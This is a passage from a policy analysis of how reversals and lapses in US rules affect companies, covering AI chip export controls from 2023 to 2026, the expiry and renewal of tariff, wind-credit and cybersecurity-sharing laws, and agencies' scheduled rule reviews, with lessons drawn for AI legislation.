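The delay also cast doubt on a restriction that the government meant to keep. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. For the fastest chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from its old section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the new requirement, exporters had to decide whether the older one still applied.

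BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that the older requirement had never lapsed, and that non-enforcement covered only buyers without headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. It lets legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already have "until further notice".

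Two days earlier, an anonymous memo had circulated in Washington alleging that the policy let Chinese companies buy the most advanced chips abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials then argued among themselves about whether their own policy had created the gap. With officials unsure, exporters' lawyers could hardly have been certain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig agreed with BIS on the law, but wrote in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that the pause was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

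Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a guess of hundreds of thousands, which came from a single unnamed source quoted by the South China Morning Post. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, infers from the guidance that American companies had made illegal sales, but the guidance mentions only that BIS had received questions.

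This was a drafting failure more than a policy choice. The 2025 press release could have stated in one sentence that the 2023 requirement stayed in force. BIS had made similar mistakes in its 2022 and 2023 rules, but it published corrected text for those. This time it left the text unchanged and only told exporters a year later which half of the provision to follow.

### The H20 and the H200

Policy on direct sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also told investors it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

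In July, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. In August, President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia reported that month that officials expected "15% or more" but had published no regulation requiring it. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the US Constitution bars taxes on exports and the export control law bars fees for licence applications. Nvidia had permission to sell, but a court or a later official might reject the terms.

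By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when licences were available.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. It also limits each product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to American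 customers, as Pillsbury explains. That ceiling will stop rising as American buyers move to newer chips.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the government at the same time raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Since the chips must enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its share through an import tariff instead of an export tax. This arrangement was sounder than the one for the H20 because exporters could read the terms.

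China again kept sales down. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted. Later that month, it reported that the government had approved a first batch. In late February, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from its H200 licences and did not know whether China would allow imports.

The chips explain little of this reversal. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, and nine months later it opened the way for sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was already on sale in April 2025, so the H200 had not become obsolete between the two decisions.

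### The affiliates rule

BIS maintains lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. Until September 2025, a listed company's subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. The affiliates rule then extended the restrictions, with immediate effect, to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Exporters now had to find out who owned their customers, directly or indirectly.

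The rule lasted six weeks. On 9 October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, the two governments agreed to suspend the US rule and the Chinese controls. BIS (2025) suspended the US rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

Such a suspension is the opposite of a sunset clause, because the restriction returns unless officials act. Exporters could not safely scrap their ownership checks, and those without any had to decide whether to build them for a rule that might never return. The law firm ArentFox Schiff feared that the suspended rule would stay in the regulations and confuse exporters, as the AI Diffusion Rule had.

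BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), published on the day the year-long suspension was due to end, extended it to 10 January 2027, leaving the restriction neither in force nor repealed. Its background section gives no reason for choosing two months. The same day, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities and linked it to the latest round of trade talks, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. The matching periods suggest that the timetable follows the negotiations.

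A two-month extension makes it hard for exporters to plan. Under the waiting model from the first section, a company delays compliance spending if it thinks the rule may soon change. In this case it can wait at little cost until just before each deadline, but if the rule then returns, it may not have time to check thousands of customers. The one-year suspension at least gave companies time to plan.

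### The November 2026 rule

BIS acknowledged in October 2023 that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad, but the gap stayed open for three more years. The agency had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

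By November 2026 the gap was large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated China could have remote access to computing power equal to about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026 (with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million) and 2.8 million a year later. The US government has not published an estimate.

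BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on publication on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to "significant" computing power, defined as a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000 across all the chips involved. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which add up to about 32 million, so renting a similar cluster would provide almost three times the limit.

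The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese company could try to stay below it by renting from unconnected providers, though training one model across them would be slow. The rule also covers data centres that start serving Chinese companies after receiving the chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

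A second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which had covered all five countries.

The rule took effect for new shipments three days after its release, although a 30-day savings clause protects qualifying goods already on their way. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The short notice for shipments gives buyers little time to rush in chips, while the longer deadline for data centres lets existing services continue in the meantime. However, public comments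 close on 19 January, which leaves BIS only four weeks to correct any mistakes before the February deadline.

The change was also not a complete surprise. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the main measure before its release, and Congress had been considering a bill on the same subject. Chinese companies that expected the change had ample time to sign rental contracts.

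The legality of past conduct is again in dispute. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore face questions about arrangements they had reason to think were lawful.

How officials will interpret the rule is even less certain because BIS did not write it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS now has to explain the rule's 132 pages, and it gave some wrong explanations even of the text it wrote itself in 2023.

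### Did the reversals damage credibility?

If companies and governments had stopped trusting US chip policy, they would probably have changed what they bought, built and forecast. Some did, but partly for other reasons.

Nvidia's revenue forecasts are the clearest sign that the company doubted its sales to China would go ahead. From mid-2025, it left China's data centre market out of them, even after the US government had agreed to license the H20. It did the same in February 2026, after the H200 rule. A forecast is more informative than a complaint from a company that wants looser rules, because investors can hold the company to it. But the US and Chinese governments could each block a sale, and the forecasts don't show how much Nvidia doubted each of them.

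Rodrik's argument about reforms that investors expect to fail applies here. Suppose Nvidia again built up stock worth $4.5 billion for China, with a one in five chance that the US or Chinese government would stop the sales before delivery. The expected loss would be $900 million, and profit on successful sales would have to cover it. The US government can reduce its part of that risk by promising to honour licences already granted, but it cannot control Chinese customs.

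The large fall in H20 sales doesn't appear to mean that Chinese companies gave up Nvidia chips for domestic ones by choice. They still appear to have wanted American chips, which they rented abroad and reportedly bought through subsidiaries. The Chinese government was pressing them to buy domestic chips, and had supported its own chip industry long before 2025. Frequent changes in US policy did, however, strengthen the case for a domestic supplier.

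Foreign governments have responded cautiously. Singapore's government said that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the November rule with US officials, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Malaysia said its data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Both responses suggest that the governments expect the United States to enforce the rule, which also threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule's credibility also depends on whether governments trust its terms to last, and neither statement shows that they do.

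The rule's effect on investment will take longer to judge. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts quoted by CNA warn that closer scrutiny could slow growth. A useful test would be whether new projects shift towards American-owned operators, which are exempt from the country licences, or towards Chinese chips. Two weeks after the rule took effect, there is no evidence either way.

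The subsidiary episode is the most direct evidence of damage, if the reports of sales are right. Because the government had said it would not enforce one rule, some exporters acted as though a different restriction, from 2023, had ended. Companies now have less reason to believe BIS when it says it "is enforcing" a requirement, until they see a penalty.

### New facts and new goals

The administration considered the AI Diffusion Rule a mistake, and argued that keeping it to look consistent would have harmed American companies and annoyed friendly governments. Officials defended the chip sales by arguing that Chinese developers would otherwise build on Huawei's products. They also valued the restrictions as leverage, and the affiliates rule offers some support for this. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that, in exchange for the suspension,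 China agreed to suspend its October 2025 controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other materials. The October controls came ten days after the affiliates rule and may have been retaliation for it, so suspending them may only have restored the earlier position. But the general licences were a real gain, because they effectively removed some controls dating from 2023.

Critics reply that China learns from each bargain to treat American security controls as negotiable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and that the licence conditions create ambiguity and are hard to enforce. FDD calls for stronger and more clearly enforceable controls. Both organisations object to the content of the policy as well as its instability, so a stable policy of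 selling H200s would not satisfy them.

One way to separate these two complaints is to ask whether an official with unchanged goals would have made the same revision after learning something new. The October 2023 update passes this test, because BIS had learned that the A800 and H800 were nearly as useful as the chips it had restricted. The H20 restriction probably passes too, since the chip's fast memory made it good at running trained models. So does the remote access rule, although it came late. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, allowing the H200 and suspending the affiliates rule do not pass, because the new administration had different aims or wanted something from China in return.

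Huawei's progress is a harder case because it is a technical fact, and the US government had raised its supercomputer limits on similar grounds. But if it had been the main reason for allowing the H200, the limit should have depended on an estimate of what Huawei could make, whereas the January rule's volume cap depends on American sales.

Companies can prepare for revisions that follow observable facts. Nvidia's engineers could see that a chip just under a threshold might be the next to need a licence. But they could not have predicted from a data sheet that the government would restrict the H20 in April, allow it in July and ask for 15% of the revenue in August. Kydland and Prescott's case for rules that change with observable facts does not cover changes like the H20 reversals.

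The timing of a rule can make it hard to tell whether technology or politics prompted it. The remote access rule addressed a technical gap that officials had known about for years, but they released it on the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. It came days after Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal involving a Chinese business associate. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. A company watching only the technology would have expected the rule much earlier.

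In November 2026 Trump said that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced them, according to EconoTimes. His remark does not bind anyone, whereas a published rule allowing sales of chips a fixed number of generations old would be easy to predict, whatever its effect on security. Congress is considering a different way to limit reversals. The AI Overwatch Act, which has advanced into negotiations over the annual defence bill, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China. The act would make it slower and harder to loosen controls, but would do little to stop an administration from tightening them without notice.

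## Laws that lapse unless renewed: tariffs, wind power and cybersecurity

The damage from changing rules is hard to isolate in the chip market because so much else affected it after 2022. Laws with expiry dates are easier to study, because everyone knows the date in advance and can often work out what will happen if the law lapses. The United States has put expiry dates on China's tariff status, a tax credit for wind power and legal protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

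### China's yearly tariff renewal

In the 1990s, the US charged low "normal" tariff rates on goods from most countries and the much higher rates of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 on goods from some communist countries. Chinese goods had received the normal rates since 1980, but only under a waiver that the President had to renew every year and that Congress could overturn. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress voted every year on whether to revoke the normal rates for China, and the House of Representatives voted to revoke them three times.

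China never lost the normal tariff rates. In 2000 they averaged 4%, while the fallback rates would have averaged 31%, according to *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017). That October, an act of Congress provided that the normal rates would become permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it did in December 2001.

The tariffs that importers paid hardly changed in 2001, so they can't explain the boom in Chinese exports that followed. But China was also reforming its economy, and exports might have boomed anyway. To isolate the effect of the threat of higher tariffs, economists compared products by the gap between the fallback rate and the normal rate, as the Richmond Fed explains. Exporters of products with a small gap had little to fear from the yearly vote, but losing it could have priced those with a large gap out of the American market.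 If the threat had been holding trade back, exports of the large-gap products should have grown most once it ended.

Handley and Limão found that they did. They converted each gap into the share of profits that an exporter would lose. If profits vary inversely with the cube of the price that buyers pay, then at the average rates, the cost of $100 worth of goods would rise 26%, from $104 to $131, and profits would halve. The faster export growth appeared only in industries where entering the US market had unrecoverable costs, such as the cost of finding American customers, as the option value of waiting predicts.

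They estimate that ending the threat accounted for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the US from 2000 to 2005 and benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. The result held in comparisons with US imports from other countries and with China's exports elsewhere, so a general rise in American demand or Chinese output doesn't explain it.

A threatened tariff also raises the average tariff that exporters expect, which would deter them even without uncertainty. Handley and Limão used their model to separate this effect from that of uncertainty. A large part of the change in trade and prices came from narrowing the range of possible tariffs around the same average, and the rest came from fixing the tariff below that average.

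Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, used the same gaps to study American jobs and found that employment fell more after 2000 in industries with larger gaps. They found no similar pattern in the European Union, whose tariff policy towards China had not changed. Permanent status gave American companies more reason to buy from China, and gave Chinese companies more reason to invest in serving the US. In an earlier version from the Federal Reserve Board, they add that permanent status may also have led American manufacturers to invest in methods that needed fewer workers. The yearly vote had therefore protected some American workers until it ended.

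Importers also changed the timing of their purchases. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found in monthly data that trade rose before each renewal decision and fell after it. Trade swung from peak to trough by 62% of the possible tariff change, or about 17% for a product facing a 27-point increase. They used the size of the rise before the decision to infer how likely importers thought a tariff increase was.

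The stockpiling formula given earlier shows how such an inference can work. Suppose storage costs 1% of a product's value per month and the tariff could rise by 27 points. If importers bring forward one month's supply, they must put the chance of the rise at about 1 in 27, or 3.7%. The study estimated an average chance of 3.2% a year. In an earlier summary with the same title, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019) estimated that the chance peaked at 11% in 1994 and called it negligible by the end of the decade.

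Such a small risk could hold back so much trade because it added up over the life of an investment. An importer buying a single shipload faced only the next renewal vote, but a company building a factory to serve American customers for ten years faced ten. With a 3.2% chance of failure at each vote, the chance that at least one would fail was 28%.

A stronger objection concerns when uncertainty faded. Trade responds slowly to a tariff cut, and Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl, in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, cite research in which the long-run response is more than three times the short-run one. They attribute much of the growth after 2001 to a delayed response to earlier reforms, above all the tariff cut of 1980. This is difficult to rule out because the gap between the two rates measures both the threat that ended in 2001 and, roughly, the cut China received in 1980, so a slow response to the cut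 would appear in the same products. Handley and Limão allowed for different growth trends across broad sectors, which deals with part of the problem, but their figure of over a third is best treated as a high estimate.

The case also compares annual renewal with no renewal, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm renewal every five years would have done. If each vote carried the same 3.2% risk, holding two votes in ten years instead of ten would have cut the total risk from 28% to about 6%. But legislators might have taken rarer votes more seriously, and the risk per vote might then have been higher.

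### The wind power tax credit

Since 1992 the US government has given wind farms a tax credit for the electricity they produce in their first ten years. The credit was worth 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour when the Center for Progressive Reform published *Subsidizing in Spurts*. Congress let the credit lapse several times, then revived it. A wind farm that qualified before an expiry date kept its credit for the full ten years, so the deadline affected only unfinished farms.

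| Year | Status of the credit | New US wind capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Due to expire in December | 1,700 |
| 2002 | Lapsed until March | 400 |
| 2003 | Due to expire in December | 1,700 |
| 2004 | Lapsed until October | 400 |
| 2005 | Renewed in August, before expiry | 2,400 |
| 2012 | Due to expire in December | 13,100 |
| 2013 | Renewed in the first days of January | 1,100 |

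New wind capacity fell by about three-quarters in 2002, when the credit was available for about ten months, and by over 90% in 2013, when it was available for almost the whole year. That wind farms were unprofitable without the credit therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though *How does uncertainty in renewable energy policy affect decisions to invest* gives it some support. In its model, investors without the credit need a higher price for renewable electricity certificates, which wind farms sell alongside their power.

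Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argues that uncertainty about whether the wind tax credit will be renewed delays investment by disrupting contract negotiations. A wind developer usually needs a long-term contract with an electricity company before it can borrow money to build. Suppose the developer must earn 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2-cent credit would let it sell at 5, and the electricity company could buy gas power at 8. The two can agree on a price between 5 and 8 if both know the credit will continue, or between 7 and 8 if both know it has ended for good. But if Congress may revive the credit within months, the electricity company won't commit to paying 7 cents for twenty years, and the developer can't risk accepting 6. They therefore wait, even though the project would be worth building with or without the credit.

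Barradale also asked energy professionals to suppose that the credit had ended permanently. At least 274 of them thought some new wind projects would still go ahead. This answer is useful because anyone campaigning for the credit had a reason to say the opposite.

Some of the collapse occurred because developers rushed to finish projects before a deadline, which left fewer for the following year. The rules also changed in 2013. Before then, developers had to finish a wind farm by the deadline, but now they only had to start building it, so they could qualify in 2013 and complete the work later. The yearly totals don't show how much of each fall came from stalled contracts and how much from projects shifted to an earlier or later year.

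Rushing also had drawbacks. Barradale notes that repeatedly expanding and shrinking is expensive for the industry, and that the cycle discouraged long-term investment. In another study of the wind industry, Chen argues that short policy windows led investors to focus on immediate incentives when they should have been planning further ahead. Turbines were improving quickly, so a developer who hurried to meet a deadline might be stuck for decades with a worse model than one on sale two years later.

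In 2005, 2006 and 2008, Congress renewed the wind tax credit before it ran out. New wind capacity rose every year from 2005 to 2009, even though most renewals lasted only a year or two. Rising gas prices and state renewable energy targets helped. Still, the contrast with 2002 and 2004, when Congress renewed the credit late, suggests that late renewal did more harm than frequent renewal. A legislature that votes a year before expiry gives companies time to sign contracts under the new terms.

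### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 and set it to expire after ten years. The law encourages companies to tell the government and one another about signs of an attack, such as a malicious website. It shields them from lawsuits for sharing within its rules, exempts the sharing from antitrust law, and keeps the information out of public records.

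The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the government shut down. Congress revived it on 12 November through 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and on 3 February extended it to 30 September, according to DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), and that date still stood in late November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

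Sharing of cyber threat information slowed during the first lapse, but less than a former Defense Department adviser had predicted. Baker McKenzie's *CISA liability protections terminate* (2025) reports the adviser's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". Axios's *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reports that two weeks into the lapse, according to industry sources, companies that used to share routinely were consulting lawyers first. Some security companies promised to carry on as before. Halcyon said it would act as though the protections still applied because it expected Congress to renew them, according to MeriTalk's *Shutdown leaves cyber info sharing in legal limbo, experts warn*.

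Companies that kept sharing during the lapse were covered after all, because the February extension applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Those that stopped had not needed to, and companies that expect Congress to do the same again have less reason to stop next time. But nobody had promised retroactive cover in October 2025, so a company's lawyers could hardly have relied on it.

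The lapse seems to have hurt sharing with the government more than sharing between companies. Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* reports that Errol Weiss, the security chief of a group through which health organisations exchange threat information, saw almost no effect among its members but called their willingness to share with the federal government "the real hit". A year later, Michael Daniel, who heads a similar alliance of security companies, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" under the short extensions, but that the law's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If so, counts of information from existing members would miss much of the damage.

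A reported fall of more than 70% in sharing through formal channels after the law lapsed deserves little weight. The figure comes from CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), an opinion article by a security company's head of policy that cites unnamed preliminary data. The totals were also erratic while the law was in force. According to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, the government's automated sharing system carried 12.0 million threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, 0.8 million in 2022 and 10.3 million in 2024. The fall in 2022 came after one federal agency stopped contributing. In 2024 a single company supplied over 80% of the indicators in each of the system's two main collections.

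The number of participants had also fallen by 65% while the law was still in force, from a peak of 304 in 2020 to 105. The inspector general blamed weak recruitment. Companies' sharing evidently depended on more than legal protection, and the earlier decline makes it harder to tell what effect the lapse had. The best regular figures came from reports on sharing that the law required inspectors general to produce every two years, but this requirement was also due to end in September 2025, just when the figures would be most useful.

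Uncertainty affected the government too. Less than a week before the law first expired, the agency that ran the system had no approved plan for continuing it, though the agency said it had no immediate intention of closing it. The system cost about $1 million a month to run, and if companies shared less information, officials would have had to decide whether it was worth the money.

### Does an expiry date force a decision?

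The main argument for sunset clauses is that legislators rarely reopen a law that continues by itself. An expiry date makes them decide whether to renew it. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2025) calls such a date a "backstop for unintended consequences" and says it can stop a programme from outliving its usefulness.

The cybersecurity law is a good candidate for such a decision. Its definitions don't specifically mention AI or the industrial control systems that run pipelines and power plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Daniel wants it to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains an AI model on a rival model's outputs without permission. In October 2025 some House members preferred an extension of one or two years so they would have time to consider changes. The Congressional Research Service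 says a short extension can allow useful observation, but a long one gives companies more certainty.

Expiry forced Congress to act, but the easiest action was to postpone the expiry date. Congress has so far passed three short extensions and updated none of the definitions. It put each one into a spending bill that it needed to pass for other reasons, so members could keep the law in force without debating its contents.

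Expiry also changes who can block legislation. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the cybersecurity law, won't support a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies over what people post. He would need a majority to pass that restriction if the law were permanent, but because it expires, he can hold up its long-term renewal even though it has support from both parties. A defender of sunset clauses could reply that they should work this way, since they make a law's supporters win consent for it again, but that argument is more persuasive when the dispute is about the law itself.

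The other two cases support the argument better. In 2004, Congress revived the production credit after a nine-month lapse and added new energy sources to it. When it renewed the credit in 2013, it changed the construction deadline. The yearly votes on China kept human rights on Congress's agenda for a decade and ended in a lasting decision. It is doubtful that they gave the US much leverage over China, since by the late 1990s importers were behaving as if there was almost no chance of revocation.

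### What carries over to rules on AI

Wind developers and Chinese exporters knew what would happen if the law lapsed. An exporter in 1999 could look up the tariff that would apply if China lost its status, estimate the loss and decide whether an investment was worth the risk. An AI developer waiting for a revised safety rule may not be able to do this, because the new version could require different tests, cover different models or drop the requirement altogether. Even a developer that knows a change is coming can't calculate how much of its compliance work will be wasted. The tariff studies don't measure this kind of uncertainty, so their estimates could be too low or too high for AI.

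If a safety law expires without a replacement, other laws still apply, but they may be vague. When the 2015 cybersecurity law lapsed, companies had to rely on ordinary liability and antitrust law, and their lawyers had to work out what that allowed. The 2015 law had also overridden conflicting state laws. If a federal AI law did the same and then lapsed, developers could suddenly have to follow dozens of state rules they had been free to ignore.

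How companies respond to a deadline also depends on whether the law offers a benefit or imposes a duty. Wind developers hurried because they would lose money by missing the date. An AI developer required to build a costly testing laboratory has reason to wait if the requirement may expire next year. An AI law that offered legal protection in return for testing would be closer to the cybersecurity law, and companies might keep testing during a lapse if they expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively.

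The risk from yearly renewal also depends on how long an investment takes to pay off. At the tariff study's 3.2% yearly risk, the chance of a failed renewal is 6% over two years and 28% over ten. At that rate, a developer testing a model it will replace within a year faces little risk. The risk is greater for the operator of a data centre or a company deciding whether to train a large staff of safety testers. Yearly expiry would therefore do the least harm to rules about individual models and the most to rules that require lasting investment.

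The harm will be harder to measure for AI laws. Economists could study the tariff threat because it differed across thousands of products and customs officials recorded trade every month. A frontier AI law applies to a handful of companies, all of which face the same expiry date. If its reporting duties expire with the rest of the law, as the cybersecurity law's were due to, legislators will have to decide whether to renew it without knowing what the lapse did. Putting the reporting duties in a provision with a later expiry date would avoid this with little downside.

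## Scheduled reviews and sunset laws: how often they work

Companies that rely on a tax credit or a liability shield lose out as soon as it expires, but a missed review rarely has an immediate effect because the old rule stays in force. For decades, US lawmakers have ordered agencies to review their rules on subjects from air pollution to telecommunications, so there is a long record of how agencies responded.

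### Do agencies carry out required reviews?

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University surveyed these requirements for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. They built a database of periodic reviews, chose a representative sample and interviewed staff at several agencies. In a summary in The Regulatory Review, they report that at least 20 statutes require reviews at fixed intervals, and at least 20 others require them only "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carried out these reviews inconsistently. The interviews suggested that agencies were more likely to do a review when a statute required it and specified the interval.

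A fixed review interval gives the agency a clear deadline. If the law only requires review "periodically", it is hard to take the agency to court, because nobody can say exactly when it has failed to comply. But the deadline may not be the only reason fixed intervals work better, since Congress probably sets them for the programmes it watches most closely.

Bennear and Wiener also found more ordinary obstacles, such as short staffing, competing duties and a reluctance among officials to criticise their own past work. The agencies that managed best collected data and kept people working on the subject between reviews. Others rushed to finish a report just before it was due.

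Presidential orders to review rules seem to have achieved less than statutes. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes a series of these orders, beginning with President Carter's in 1978. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to find rules worth dropping, and an economist who had advised the administration later wrote that it was hard to identify any specific changes that resulted. In 2002 the White House budget office invited the public to nominate outdated rules. People named 71, and agencies were supposed to defend 23 of them in writing, but by 2004 the office had evidently abandoned the exercise.

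McCray and colleagues also checked six official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any were kept. Their search was informal and a review may leave little public trace, so some of the reviews may have happened. Still, a promise looks weak without a statute requiring the review, and the lapsed six-monthly reviews of supercomputer limits are consistent with that.

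### Air quality standards every five years

The best-developed scheduled review in US regulation covers the national limits on six common air pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets these limits, and since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required it to review each one every five years, starting in 1980. Congress added the requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate versions of a bill.

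EPA's research staff start a review by summarising what is known about how a pollutant affects health. A committee of outside scientists then checks that the summary is complete and current. EPA's policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency only after that check. This order keeps people with a stake in the answer away from the evidence until others have assessed it.

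EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Even so, by 2009 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits, tightening some and relaxing others. It had changed the limit for particulate matter (tiny airborne particles such as soot) three times since 1980, while a strict five-year cycle would have meant six reviews. Some reviews may properly have ended without a change, so the difference does not measure the delay exactly. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might have been adequate, given how slowly the science moved and how carefully EPA worked.

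EPA also changed what it measured as a result of its particulate reviews. It first limited the total weight of particles in the air, because early policy was aimed at visible black smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it limited particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Export officials, however, kept MTOPS through several reviews of the supercomputer limits. The most likely reason is that EPA had to look again at how particles affect people, which could expose a bad measure, while export officials mainly asked how fast the next year's computers would be.

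Generous funding also helped. Congress gave EPA considerably more for particulate research than the agency had requested, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the coming reviews. Few rules have benefits large enough to justify that much research. By official estimates, Clean Air Act rules produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all US federal regulation, and one analyst attributed 90% of that share to reductions in particulates. These figures imply that particulate rules accounted for about two-thirds of all the benefits, though the estimates are very uncertain.

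Lawmakers who want to copy the arrangement for AI will find that the evidence can go out of date much faster. Soot does not change between reviews, so a health study from the first year of a cycle is still useful in the fifth. A study of what one AI model can do may be out of date before the agency has finished summarising it.

### Five programmes out of 32

McCray and colleagues use the term *planned adaptation* for a programme that commits in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and gathers new evidence for that review. They collected 32 promising federal initiatives from the legal literature and from suggestions by lawyers and officials, but only five met this definition.

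More than half of the 32 failed because nobody had carried them out or because they had changed nothing of substance. Some of the others changed rules without seeking fresh evidence about how the rules had worked. A few gathered such evidence but did not use it to change rules. The highway safety agency, for example, had an active programme that studied the effects of its past rules and published a series of reports, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used a report to adjust a rule.

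The figure of five in 32 can't be generalized to all regulation, because people had suggested these initiatives as good examples. The share among ordinary rules is presumably lower, although an informal search could also have missed some good ones.

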